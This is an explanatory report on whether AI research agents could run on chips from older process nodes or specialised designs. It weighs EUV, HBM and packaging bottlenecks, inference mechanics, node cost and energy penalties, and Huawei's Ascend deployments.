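# Running AI research on older process nodes and specialised inference chips

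## The limits on leading-edge chips and how a language model uses hardware

AI systems can do parts of research, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and analysing the results. These systems are usually built around a large language model, a program that produces text (including computer code) one small piece at a time. Running a model after it has been trained is called inference, and it takes place on specialised processors in data centres. Running twice as many of these systems at once, with the same model and software, requires roughly twice as much inference hardware, so the supply of suitable chips limits how much research AI systems can do.

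In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had enough inference capacity for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks (*Our latest work*). In May 2026 the group added that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Raw arithmetic capacity is an imperfect guide to the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that agent capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

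Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* lists three inputs these chips need: processor dies (the rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic) from the most advanced factories, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. The advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a printing technique, and only one company sells the machines for it.

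Other designs need less of these inputs. Some use processors made in older factories. Others keep the model in memory on the processor itself, wire it permanently into the silicon, or replace HBM with cheaper memory. Whether such chips could do the same research at an acceptable cost depends on what each scarce input contributes and how a language model uses the hardware.

### EUV, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

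Chip factories print circuits with light. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the factory coats a silicon disc called a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, which works like a stencil. It then develops the coating, etches away the exposed material underneath, and repeats the cycle for layer after layer. Shorter wavelengths print smaller features. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), while the most advanced machines before them use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nm. EUV light is hard to make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. According to its *Light and lasers*, the machines eject tiny droplets of molten tin, flatten each one with a weak laser pulse and vaporise it with a stronger pulse, which turns the tin into a plasma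 that emits EUV light. Each machine repeats this process 50,000 times a second.

A factory without EUV can still print features finer than a single 193 nm exposure allows by building up the pattern of one layer in several steps, a method known as multi-patterning. The extra steps take time and masks, and each can introduce a defect.

HBM addresses a different problem, the speed at which data reaches the processor. Most computers keep their working data in DRAM, a dense and fairly cheap memory on separate chips, and the connection between those chips and the processor limits how much data can move per second. HBM makers widen that connection by stacking up to 16 DRAM dies, running vertical wires (through-silicon vias) through the stack, and giving it 1,024 connecting pins, or 2,048 in the newest generation. The stack sits right beside the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for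 Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a bandwidth of about 1,600 gigabytes per second for one HBM4 stack and about 51 for one ordinary DDR5 module, although the module holds more data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's HBM.

Processors also have some memory, called SRAM, on the die itself. It is next to the arithmetic units and is much faster to reach than memory outside the chip. But each bit of SRAM takes several transistors, so the same data occupies far more silicon in SRAM than in DRAM.

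Packaging once meant little more than sealing a finished die in a protective case and adding connectors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that conventional packaging cannot provide the density of connections that modern AI chips require. Advanced packaging puts several dies into one package with very short, dense connections between them. In the usual arrangement for AI chips, called 2.5D, the processor and its HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that holds only fine wiring. TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. IAPS describes two variants: an embedded bridge (EMIB), which does a similar job without a large interposer, and 3D packaging, which stacks the dies.

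The main bottleneck has shifted among these inputs. Epoch AI finds that it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and HBM later in 2025, and expects the HBM shortage to continue through 2027. Advanced processor dies were less of a constraint, because AI chip designers could outbid the makers of phones, PCs and network equipment that use the same factories. Epoch AI expects this slack to shrink as AI chips move to the newest factories. The packaging shortage may also have eased only partly, since TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) still reported a CoWoS shortage in April 2026, along with fierce competition for the newest manufacturing capacity.

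### Process nodes

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The industry names nodes in nanometres (28, 14, 7, 5, 3), and a smaller number means a later generation with more transistors in the same area. The number is no longer a measurement; WikiChip, an online reference on chips, calls "7 nm" a commercial name that represents no dimension of the transistor. Each node has its own design rules, and engineers design a chip for one factory's process, so moving a chip to another node normally requires new design work.

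The main difference between nodes in their use of scarce inputs is whether they need EUV. Older nodes do not, including the 28 nm and 16/14 nm generations and TSMC's original 7 nm process, N7. AnandTech's *TSMC* reported in 2018 that N7 used deep ultraviolet light, and according to WikiChip, some layers at 7 nm required quadruple patterning. The "7 nm" name alone doesn't show whether a process uses EUV. Cadence (2020), a company that sells chip-design software, lists N7 as free of EUV but lists N7+, TSMC's second 7 nm process, as using it on some layers. According to AnandTech, TSMC used EUV on four non-critical layers of N7+, partly to learn how to run the machines.

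Trailing EUV nodes, the 6, 5 and 4 nm classes, need EUV but are no longer the newest. TSMC's 6 nm process depends on EUV only mildly, so TSMC could keep the design rules of N7, and customers can move a 7 nm design to it with little change. At 5 nm the dependence is complete, and Cadence described TSMC's N5 as impossible to manufacture with immersion lithography, the most refined form of deep ultraviolet printing.

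The newest nodes are 3 nm and 2 nm, and leading AI chips have only recently moved to them. Epoch AI lists AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU (its in-house AI processor) at 3 nm, while Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use 4 nm-class processes and Amazon's Trainium2 uses 5 nm. Much of the hardware that runs today's best models is therefore already "trailing". A chip designed for 5 nm instead of 3 nm doesn't have to compete for the newest factories, but making it still requires ASML's EUV machines.

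### How a model produces a token

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that the developer sets during training and that stay fixed during inference. The reference model used as an example here has 1 trillion weights of 4 bits each, or 500 gigabytes in all. Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or fragments of code.

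Suppose a research agent gives this model 100,000 tokens of source code, experiment logs and instructions. The hardware converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers with the same structure. In each layer, attention combines the numbers for one token with information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both multiply these numbers by weights, which the hardware must move from memory to the arithmetic units. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

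Attention needs only two sets of numbers from each earlier token, its keys and values. These don't change once computed, so the software stores them in the KV cache and looks them up at each step instead of recomputing them for all 100,000 earlier tokens. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context because each new token adds an entry.

Inference has two phases. Prefill processes the whole input at once, fills the KV cache and produces the first output token. Decode produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and the hardware rereads the cache for each one.

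Arithmetic speed limits prefill because the hardware fetches each weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so it does many calculations per byte fetched. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates how long an input must be to keep the arithmetic units busy on Google's TPU v5e processor. With 16-bit numbers and a model that uses all its weights for every token, more than about 240 tokens is enough.

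Decode is different because each token depends on the one before it. For a single request, the hardware has to fetch all the weights it needs again for every token. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte read from memory. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, from the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives an example with tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Multiplying two such tables allows 1,365 operations per byte, while multiplying one by a single column of numbers, as decode does for one request, allows about one. The arithmetic units are then idle most of the time, and a processor with faster arithmetic but the same memory would hardly produce tokens any sooner.

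Fetching data also uses energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for reading 64 bits from off-chip DRAM, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. The gap is about a thousandfold, though the figures come from a 45 nm-class process and are only a guide to magnitude.

### Batches, long contexts and mixture of experts

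Operators reduce the memory problem by serving many requests together, and the number of requests is called the batch size. The hardware then reads the weights once to produce one new token for every request in the batch, so total output rises steeply while each user notices only a modest slowdown.

Each request has its own context and therefore its own KV cache, which the hardware must read at every step. How To Scale Your Model concludes that attention during decode remains limited by memory bandwidth at practically any batch size. Patel and Singh calculate that, with 16-bit numbers, the cache for a single context of 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 8B, a small open model, takes 17.2 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of the model's weights. The calculation illustrates how the cache grows with context length, though not every model of that generation accepts contexts this long. Model designers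 have responded with forms of attention that store less, such as multi-head latent attention, which cuts the cache by roughly a factor of ten compared with the original method.

Research agents are probably towards the demanding end of this range. An agent keeps a longer history than a chatbot, as imec notes, because code, tool output and earlier attempts accumulate in its context. Ma and Patterson note that reasoning models add further load by generating a long series of intermediate tokens before the final answer, all during decode.

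Since prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware, operators can run them on different machines. *HyPAIC* (2026), a proposal for a personal AI computer, says this is common in large data centres, but that a small machine often has to run both phases itself. The KV cache has to move from the prefill machine to the decode machine, and *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, cautions that the benefit depends on the mix of work, the cost of the connection and the scale of the system. The separation matters a good deal for chips from older nodes, because a processor with mediocre arithmetic performance could be a poor choice for prefill but still a reasonable one for decode if its memory is fast enough.

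Most of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which many smaller networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward network in a layer. A routing step selects a few experts for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, it chooses from 256. The reference model is also of this type and uses only 32 billion of its 1 trillion weights to produce each token. For a single request, the hardware therefore reads about 16 gigabytes of weights per token. All 500 gigabytes must still stay in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

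Mixture of experts thus reduces the reading and arithmetic per token, but not the memory required. Large batches lose part of the saving in reading, because different requests select different experts and the hardware has to fetch many of them. Memory capacity also determines how many chips must work together. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the reference model needs two of them for its weights alone, with KV caches requiring further space. If each chip has less memory, more chips are needed, and they exchange small messages at every step, so network delays between them slow down each step.

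### Three separate escapes

A claim that a chip avoids the bottlenecks of leading-edge hardware can mean that it avoids EUV, HBM, or advanced packaging. A design may avoid one of these but still need the others.

TSMC's original N7 process can print a 7 nm processor without EUV, but a chip that pairs the processor with HBM also needs the memory stacks and the packaging to attach them. The chip may still depend on EUV, because memory makers have begun to use it too. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that DRAM customers are adopting more EUV layers on their current nodes, for both HBM and ordinary DDR memory. heise online's *Lithography systems* also calls EUV machines essential for memory manufacturers now. A claim that a chip avoids EUV therefore has to be true of its memory as well as its processor.

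Conversely, a 5 nm processor that holds all its data in SRAM needs no HBM or interposer, but it can't be made without EUV. A third option is to stack ordinary DRAM dies directly on the processor through a custom connection. Ma and Patterson expect such designs to deliver higher bandwidth per watt than reused HBM. They avoid the need for HBM but require packaging more advanced than today's.

| Design | EUV | HBM | Advanced packaging |
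|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm processor with HBM | Not for the processor; often for the memory | Needed | Needed |
| 5 nm processor with SRAM only | Needed | Avoided | Avoided |
| 5 nm processor with ordinary DRAM modules | Needed | Avoided | Avoided |
| Custom DRAM stacked on the processor | Depends on both nodes | Avoided | Needed, in a more demanding form |
| 14 nm processor with SRAM only | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

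A chip without any advanced packaging cannot use HBM, because HBM is a stack of vertically wired dies that needs dense connections to the processor. Avoiding CoWoS alone doesn't rule out HBM, since EMIB and other packaging techniques can replace CoWoS.

The 14 nm processor that uses only SRAM avoids all three limits but has less memory capacity. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, both built processors around large amounts of SRAM. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew it and that both companies had to add external DRAM. Adding external DRAM need not involve HBM or an interposer, but DRAM made on a current node can bring back the dependence on EUV.

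## What an older process node costs in energy and silicon

A processor made on an older process node can run the same language model as a newer one, but it needs more silicon and electricity to do the same work. The node penalty describes this difference as three ratios between the older node and the newer one: the energy for the same operation, the area for the same logic (the circuits that calculate), and the area for the same amount of SRAM (on-chip memory). The energy and logic area penalties are large, but the SRAM penalty is much smaller, which matters for chips that keep a model in SRAM.

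### Energy and logic area

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how power and area change between 16 nm and 3 nm. The estimates come from published scaling equations, not measurements by a contract chipmaker. The table restates them relative to 5 nm because much of the AI hardware now in service uses 5 or 4 nm-class processes. The table's SRAM row compares the memory of three Cerebras processors, each nearly the size of a whole wafer.

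| Relative to 5 nm | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the same circuit at the same speed | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Area for the same logic | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Area for the same amount of SRAM | 2.4 | – | 1.1 | 1 | – |

Two circuits that run at the same speed do the same number of operations per second, so the ratio of their power is also the ratio of their energy per operation. A 16 nm processor therefore needs about three times as much energy per operation as a 5 nm one. It also needs about five times the logic area. Its top speed is lower because, by the same estimates, signals take about 2.5 times as long to pass through its circuits. A designer can compensate by running more circuits in parallel, which takes still more area.

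Foundries usually present a new node as a choice between speed and power. According to *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a 5 nm chip runs 15% faster than a 7 nm chip at the same power or uses 30% less power at the same performance, but a customer can't have both gains in full. The 30% saving means 7 nm uses 1.4 times the power of 5 nm, which agrees with the table. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC's newest process, N2, offers a similar choice of 15% more speed or 30% less power, along with at least 1.15 times the density.

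TSMC also claims a 4.2-fold gain in efficiency from N7 to A14, a 1.4 nm-class process whose chips aren't yet on the market. The claim applies to logic at equal speed. It is roughly consistent with TSMC's claims for the individual generations, since power cuts of 30% at each of the four steps (N5, N3, N2 and A14) would multiply to a 4.2-fold gain. Defying Moore estimates smaller gains at the newest nodes, with no power saving between 5 nm and 3 nm. On those estimates, a 7 nm chip would use about 1.4 times as much energy as a 3 nm competitor for the same work. It would use about twice as much if each generation cut power by 30%.

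At 28 nm the energy penalty is probably worse than the trend from 16 nm would suggest. TSMC's 28 nm transistors are flat, while from 16 nm onwards the current flows through an upright fin with the controlling electrode, the gate, on three sides. This lets the gate shut off the current more completely, so the chip can run at a lower voltage.

### Why voltage stopped falling

Voltage explains why recent nodes save so little energy compared with the silicon they save. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* divides the energy of an operation between switching transistors and driving the wires that connect them. Charging and discharging a wire uses CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Because voltage is squared, lowering it saves more energy than reducing capacitance by the same proportion.

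Until the mid-2000s, each new process generation reduced both the capacitance of a circuit and its voltage. The energy used each time a transistor switches is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. If engineers make every dimension of a circuit 30% smaller, the capacitance falls to about 0.7 of its old value. If they can lower the voltage by the same proportion, the switching energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34 of its old value. If the voltage can't be lowered, the energy falls only to 0.7. Reducing the voltage along with the dimensions is known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. It kept the heat from each square millimetre roughly constant even as the number of transistors in that area doubled.

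The pattern ended because a little current leaks through a transistor even when it is off. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. A chip with a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold too, or its transistors switch too slowly, but leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. This happens because of the electrons' thermal energy, which doesn't shrink with the transistor. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts to about 1 volt by the mid-2000s and have changed only slightly since.

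Chip designers still have to trade speed against leakage. SemiAnalysis notes that TSMC's N2 process offers six threshold voltages, so designers can use fast, leaky transistors where the chip needs speed and slower ones where they want to save power.

Newer chips also run hotter because area has fallen faster than power. *Defying Moore* estimates that a circuit moved from 12 nm to 3 nm takes up 14% of the area but uses 43% of the power, so each square millimetre gives off about three times as much heat. An older chip uses more electricity in total, but its heat is more spread out and easier to remove.

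### SRAM shrank much less than logic

A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. These must match closely so that the cell keeps its bit during a read but can change it during a write. Random differences between transistors matter more as they get smaller, and a large chip has billions of cells, nearly all of which must work. Engineers had also already packed the cell very tightly, so the layout changes that recently made logic denser could do less to shrink SRAM.

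Cerebras has built its wafer-sized processor on three nodes. The 16 nm version has 18 gigabytes of SRAM, and the 7 nm version has 40. The 5 nm version has 44, according to *Cerebras*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026). From 16 nm to 7 nm, SRAM capacity grew 2.2-fold while logic density grew about 2.9-fold. From 7 nm to 5 nm, SRAM capacity grew by only 10% while logic density grew by about 80%.

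These capacities measure SRAM density only indirectly, because Cerebras also chose how much of each wafer to give to memory. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM cells take up half of the silicon in the third generation. If the share was larger in the second generation, the capacities understate the gain in SRAM density between the two. But capacity hardly rose, even though logic had become so much denser that Cerebras could have kept the same computing power in less space and used the rest for memory.

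An older node is therefore less of a handicap for a chip that consists mostly of memory. The reference model's 500 gigabytes of weights would need 12 Cerebras wafers at 5 nm, 13 at 7 nm and 28 at 16 nm. Counting only the silicon, the oldest node is the cheapest per gigabyte. CSET estimates 2020 prices of $3,984 for a 16/12 nm wafer, $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer and $16,988 for a 5 nm wafer. Dividing these prices by the memory capacity of Cerebras's processors gives about $220 per gigabyte at 16 nm, $230 at 7 nm and $390 at 5 nm.

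The advantage at 16 nm disappears when the comparison includes the cost of a complete machine. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system and its attached memory server cost about $450,000, including about $20,000 for the TSMC wafer. Most of the rest goes on power delivery, cooling, memory and other equipment, and a design with 28 wafers would need far more of that equipment than one with 12. The case for 7 nm is much stronger, because 13 wafers need hardly more equipment than 12.

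The energy penalty also remains because SRAM cells are larger at 16 nm, so the wires that reach them are longer and take more energy to charge.

### What Khan and Mann calculated

An operator pays for a chip once and for its electricity every year, so a fair comparison between nodes has to combine the two costs. Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips*, a report for CSET, modelled this combined cost for equal work at each node. Policymakers had begun to consider controls on chip exports, and Khan and Mann wanted to know whether a country could make do with older chips.

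The model fixes the number of transistors at roughly what a large 5 nm processor of about 600 square millimetres holds, and calculates how much silicon that number would need at each older node. CSET's prices per wafer and per chip imply about 71 such chips per wafer at 5 nm, 40 at 7 nm, 22 at 10 nm and 12 at 16/12 nm. The same number of transistors therefore takes about six times as much silicon at 16/12 nm as at 5 nm, which is close to the estimate in Defying Moore.

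Next comes the price of a wafer. Khan and Mann estimated how much capital a foundry had invested for each wafer it could process per year, and how much of that capital a wafer used up in 2020. They then added the foundry's other costs and its markup, which come to about three times the capital used up at every node. This gives the wafer prices quoted earlier. Dividing by the number of chips per wafer gives the silicon price of one chip's worth of transistors:

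| Estimate for 2020 | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital invested per wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Capital used up per wafer | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per equivalent chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

The last steps add the cost of design, assembly, testing and packaging, and then the cost of electricity for each year of operation. Older transistors need more energy for the same work, so the electricity bill grows quickly at older nodes even where the silicon costs little more. Khan and Mann conclude in the summary of CSET's *AI Chips* that older AI chips raise overall costs at least tenfold, and that the energy quickly becomes unaffordable. In *Compute is not a commodity*, Buteau cites an estimate, from a model with the same cost items, that leading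 nodes have about a 33-fold advantage over trailing ones.

Such large factors can't apply to 16 nm or 7 nm. Compared with an equivalent 5 nm chip, a 16 nm chip has 1.4 times the silicon cost and about three times the energy cost. The combined cost therefore rises less than threefold, however many years the chip runs. At 7 nm, it is at most about 1.4 times the 5 nm cost. A factor of ten or more requires much older nodes, and the CSET table goes back as far as 90 nm.

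CSET's model sets the price of a wafer at about four times the capital used up in making it, so any error in the capital estimate causes a proportional error in the price. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site that tracks TSMC's spending factory by factory, found that its own estimates of capital per wafer matched CSET's at 90 nm but diverged increasingly at smaller nodes. The low price of older wafers also depends on factories that have already recovered most of their cost. In 2020, a 16/12 nm wafer used up only 9% of the capital invested per wafer of yearly capacity, compared with 25% at 5 nm. New 16 nm capacity would need about two thirds as much investment as new 5 nm capacity, so 16 nm wafers from a new factory would lose much of their price advantage.

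### The same calculation with current prices

Wafer prices have risen since 2020, but not enough on their own to change the result. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices of $3,000 for 28 nm in 2014, $10,000 for N7 in 2018, $16,000 for N5 in 2020 and $30,000 for N2 in 2025. TSMC doesn't comment on its prices, and large customers pay less than others. Xie and colleagues put the price of an N5 wafer at about $20,000 for 2026. At that price, the silicon for one of CSET's 5 nm chips would cost about $280.

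Estimates of the cost per transistor vary. Google's Milind Shah found that it has been flat since 28 nm and is slightly higher at 5 nm and 3 nm, according to PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* also describes it as roughly flat up to TSMC's N3E process, but rising at N2 and A16. Defying Moore estimates that it fell by about half between 12 nm and 5 nm. By any of these estimates, the silicon for the same logic costs at most about twice as much at 16 nm as at 5 nm.

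The price of a complete AI chip has changed much more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 at release in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, and HBM is the most expensive component. Buyers also pay for servers, networks and Nvidia's profit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the AI company xAI's Colossus data centre had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, with about $7 billion of hardware in total and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. This works out at $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. The silicon in the processor is worth about 1% of the $35,000.

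At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 1.5 kilowatts continuously costs about $1,300 a year. That is several times the value of the silicon, which is why electricity dominated Khan and Mann's calculation. But four years of electricity costs only 15% of what the operator paid for the hardware.

The cost of using an older node depends on how much more hardware it needs. In the best case, the same number of complete chips, with the same memory, provides the same capability, and only the electricity bill grows. In the worst case, the number of complete chips grows with the logic area, and the operator must buy a package, memory and a share of a server for each one. The table shows both cases for four years of continuous operation, using the energy and logic-area ratios from Defying Moore.

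| Cost of equal work over four years | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $15,800 | $7,500 | $5,300 |
| Total, if the hardware costs the same | $50,800 | $42,500 | $40,300 |
| Total, if the hardware grows with logic area | $201,300 | $70,500 | $40,300 |

An operator of 7 nm chips would pay 5% to 75% more than an operator of 5 nm chips, and an operator of 16 nm chips would pay about 25% to 400% more. The calculation somewhat overstates the extra electricity because it applies the penalty to all 1.5 kilowatts, part of which powers memory and networks that don't depend on the processor's node.

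Khan and Mann found that electricity makes older chips unaffordable, but at current hardware prices electricity matters far less than the number of complete chips an operator has to buy. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reaches a similar result by comparing the cost of a 400-megawatt data centre in the two countries over three years. It attributes nearly all of the difference to hardware and construction, with electricity contributing almost nothing.

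Energy still matters where power supply is the limit. A data centre with a fixed grid connection gets about a third as much arithmetic from 16 nm processors as from 5 nm ones, whatever the electricity costs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year, so this limit is becoming more common.

### How much comes from design

Comparisons between old and new chips usually mix the effect of the node with the effect of better design. Comparing Nvidia's H100 (Hopper) with its newer GB300 (Blackwell) isolates the effect of design, because both use 4 nm-class processes.

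SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark runs open models at many batch sizes. For each setting, it records the total output per graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of processor Nvidia sells for AI) and the speed each user sees. Xie and colleagues report results for the GB300 NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs share a very fast network. It produces 20 times as much output per GPU as the H100 when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times as much at 120 tokens per second.

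Blackwell's transistors are no smaller than the H100's, so transistor size can't explain a gain like this. Part of the gain comes from using more silicon, because each Blackwell GPU has two large dies instead of one. Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, while the H100 goes no lower than 8 bits, so Blackwell can do more operations with the same number of transistors and read fewer bytes for each weight. The rest comes mainly from memory and the network.

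A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of HBM. The reference model's weights take up 500 of them, leaving 140 for KV caches, or 17.5 per GPU. The 72 GPUs of an NVL72 have more than 20,000 gigabytes in total, and about 280 per GPU remain after loading one copy of the weights. Each GPU can therefore hold the contexts of 16 times as many users, who share each reading of the weights. An operator could also pool the memory of many H100 servers, but the network between servers is much slower than the one inside an NVL72 rack, and delays matter more as each user's speed rises. This probably explains why the gap is so much wider at 120 tokens per second.

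InferenceX compares whole systems, so its results don't show how much each of these changes contributed to the gain. A GB300 GPU has about twice the silicon of an H100 and draws roughly twice the power, so the gain per square millimetre or per watt at 40 tokens per second is closer to 10 times than 20 times. That is still larger than the penalty for using 16 nm instead of 5 nm.

Comparisons over longer periods give similar results. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's 16 nm flagship of 2016, at 5.5 times the price. Moving from 16 nm to 5 nm fits about 5 times as much logic in the same area and lets it run about 2.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of about 13. Other changes account for the remaining factor of about 15. The gap is larger for energy. At a National Academies event, Nvidia's William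 Dally said that AI chips had become more than 1,000 times as energy-efficient over the past decade, while the change of node contributed a factor of about 3 on the estimates used here.

How much a newer node speeds up real work also depends on what limits the work. *Defying Moore* divides a program's running time into a share b that memory bandwidth limits, a share c that arithmetic limits, and a share l that delays limit. If a new node speeds up arithmetic by a factor s and shortens the delays by a factor d, the whole program speeds up by

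1 / (b + c/s + l/d)

The share b stays the same because a chip can have the same memory bandwidth at either node. From 12 nm to 3 nm, arithmetic becomes up to 14.5 times as fast. But with 64% of the time spent on arithmetic and 10% on delays, which the article takes as typical of language models, the overall speedup is only 2.9-fold. In a test on six standard programs, the formula predicted that Nvidia's A100 would be 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor, the V100. The measured speedups were 1.2 to 2.2 times, so the formula tends to overstate the benefit.

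The 64% comes from BERT, a small language model from 2018 that reads text but doesn't generate it, so its work resembles prefill more than decode. In decode, memory bandwidth could be the limit 90% of the time and arithmetic the other 10%, in which case the same formula gives a gain of only 1.1. An older processor with equally fast memory would then produce tokens almost as quickly as a new one.

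Defying Moore presents a 12 nm design called Galileo, which drops many of the general-purpose features of a GPU. In simulation, one version delivers 2.5 times the inference throughput of the 7 nm A100 on a set of standard tests, with a die of 498 square millimetres compared with the A100's 840. A larger version delivers 1.4 times the throughput of the 5 nm H100 and is 3.8 times as power-efficient.

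Nobody has reported these results from a finished chip, and the comparison is between simulated performance and figures for real hardware. The tests use older and smaller programs, and the two versions have 16 and 32 gigabytes of HBM, much less than the GPUs they compete with. Galileo also needs HBM and the packaging to attach it, so the only requirement it would avoid is EUV for the processor. More importantly, although specialisation lets a chip on an old node catch up with a general-purpose chip on a new one, a competitor can build an equally specialised chip at 5 nm and gain from both the design and the node.

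The pace of design work can matter as much as the node. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought rose by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. A company that falls a year behind in design therefore loses about as much as it would by using 7 nm instead of 5 nm.

### Huawei's Ascend chips and the Horinger data centre

US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it has had to build AI systems without the newest nodes. Its Ascend processors now depend on SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has no EUV machines. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on 5 to 7 nm-class processes.

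Huawei's best widely deployed chip, the Ascend 910C, has about a third of the raw computing power of Nvidia's B200, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei compensates by using more chips. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes its CloudMatrix system, which connects 384 Ascend chips and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks with 6,912 optical modules. The system has the raw computing power of about 128 B200s, which would fit into two of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. It needs 18 optical modules per Ascend chip, so part of the added cost and electricity use from weaker chips comes from the network.

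The Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is the largest available test of older-node chips in service. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, measured in 8-bit operations, used 170 megawatts and had a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Its capacity was 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For each H100's worth of computing power, Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 of capital, compared with 1.5 kilowatts and $35,000 at xAI's Colossus data centre.

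The match between the power ratio of 1.4 and the estimated energy penalty of 7 nm against 5 nm is less informative than it looks. Epoch AI's power figure for Horinger covers only the computing equipment, while the one for Colossus may include cooling, in which case the true gap is wider. The cost figures also differ in scope, since the one for Colossus counts only hardware. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's electrical power from satellite images of the cooling equipment and derived its computing power partly from the known efficiency of Ascend chips, so the ratio largely reflects the chips' specifications rather than their measured efficiency at the site.

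Colossus is also an older system. Trends in AI Supercomputers finds that the performance per watt of leading systems rose 34% a year. If that pace continued from March 2025, a new system in August 2026 would need about 1 kilowatt to match the computing performance of one H100, and Horinger would use about twice as much power as its contemporaries. Most of this extra gap would come from design, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips stayed on the 4 nm class.

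Epoch AI expects the next building at Horinger to open in December 2026 and to need about as much power per H100 equivalent as the existing ones. It expects the building after that to open in early 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and to add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s for 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. That may widen the gap, but the new chip isn't necessarily worse. Epoch AI's measure counts only 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip that uses more of its power for fast memory scores badly even if it's better at decode.

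It is also uncertain whether SMIC made the chips at Horinger. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, wrote that Huawei had ordered the 910C's processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries and had imported all of the HBM. If that is true of the chips at Horinger, they show what a 7 nm processor can do, but not whether SMIC can make enough of them. Another commenter there wrote that CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy. That is roughly in line with the figures for Horinger and Colossus.

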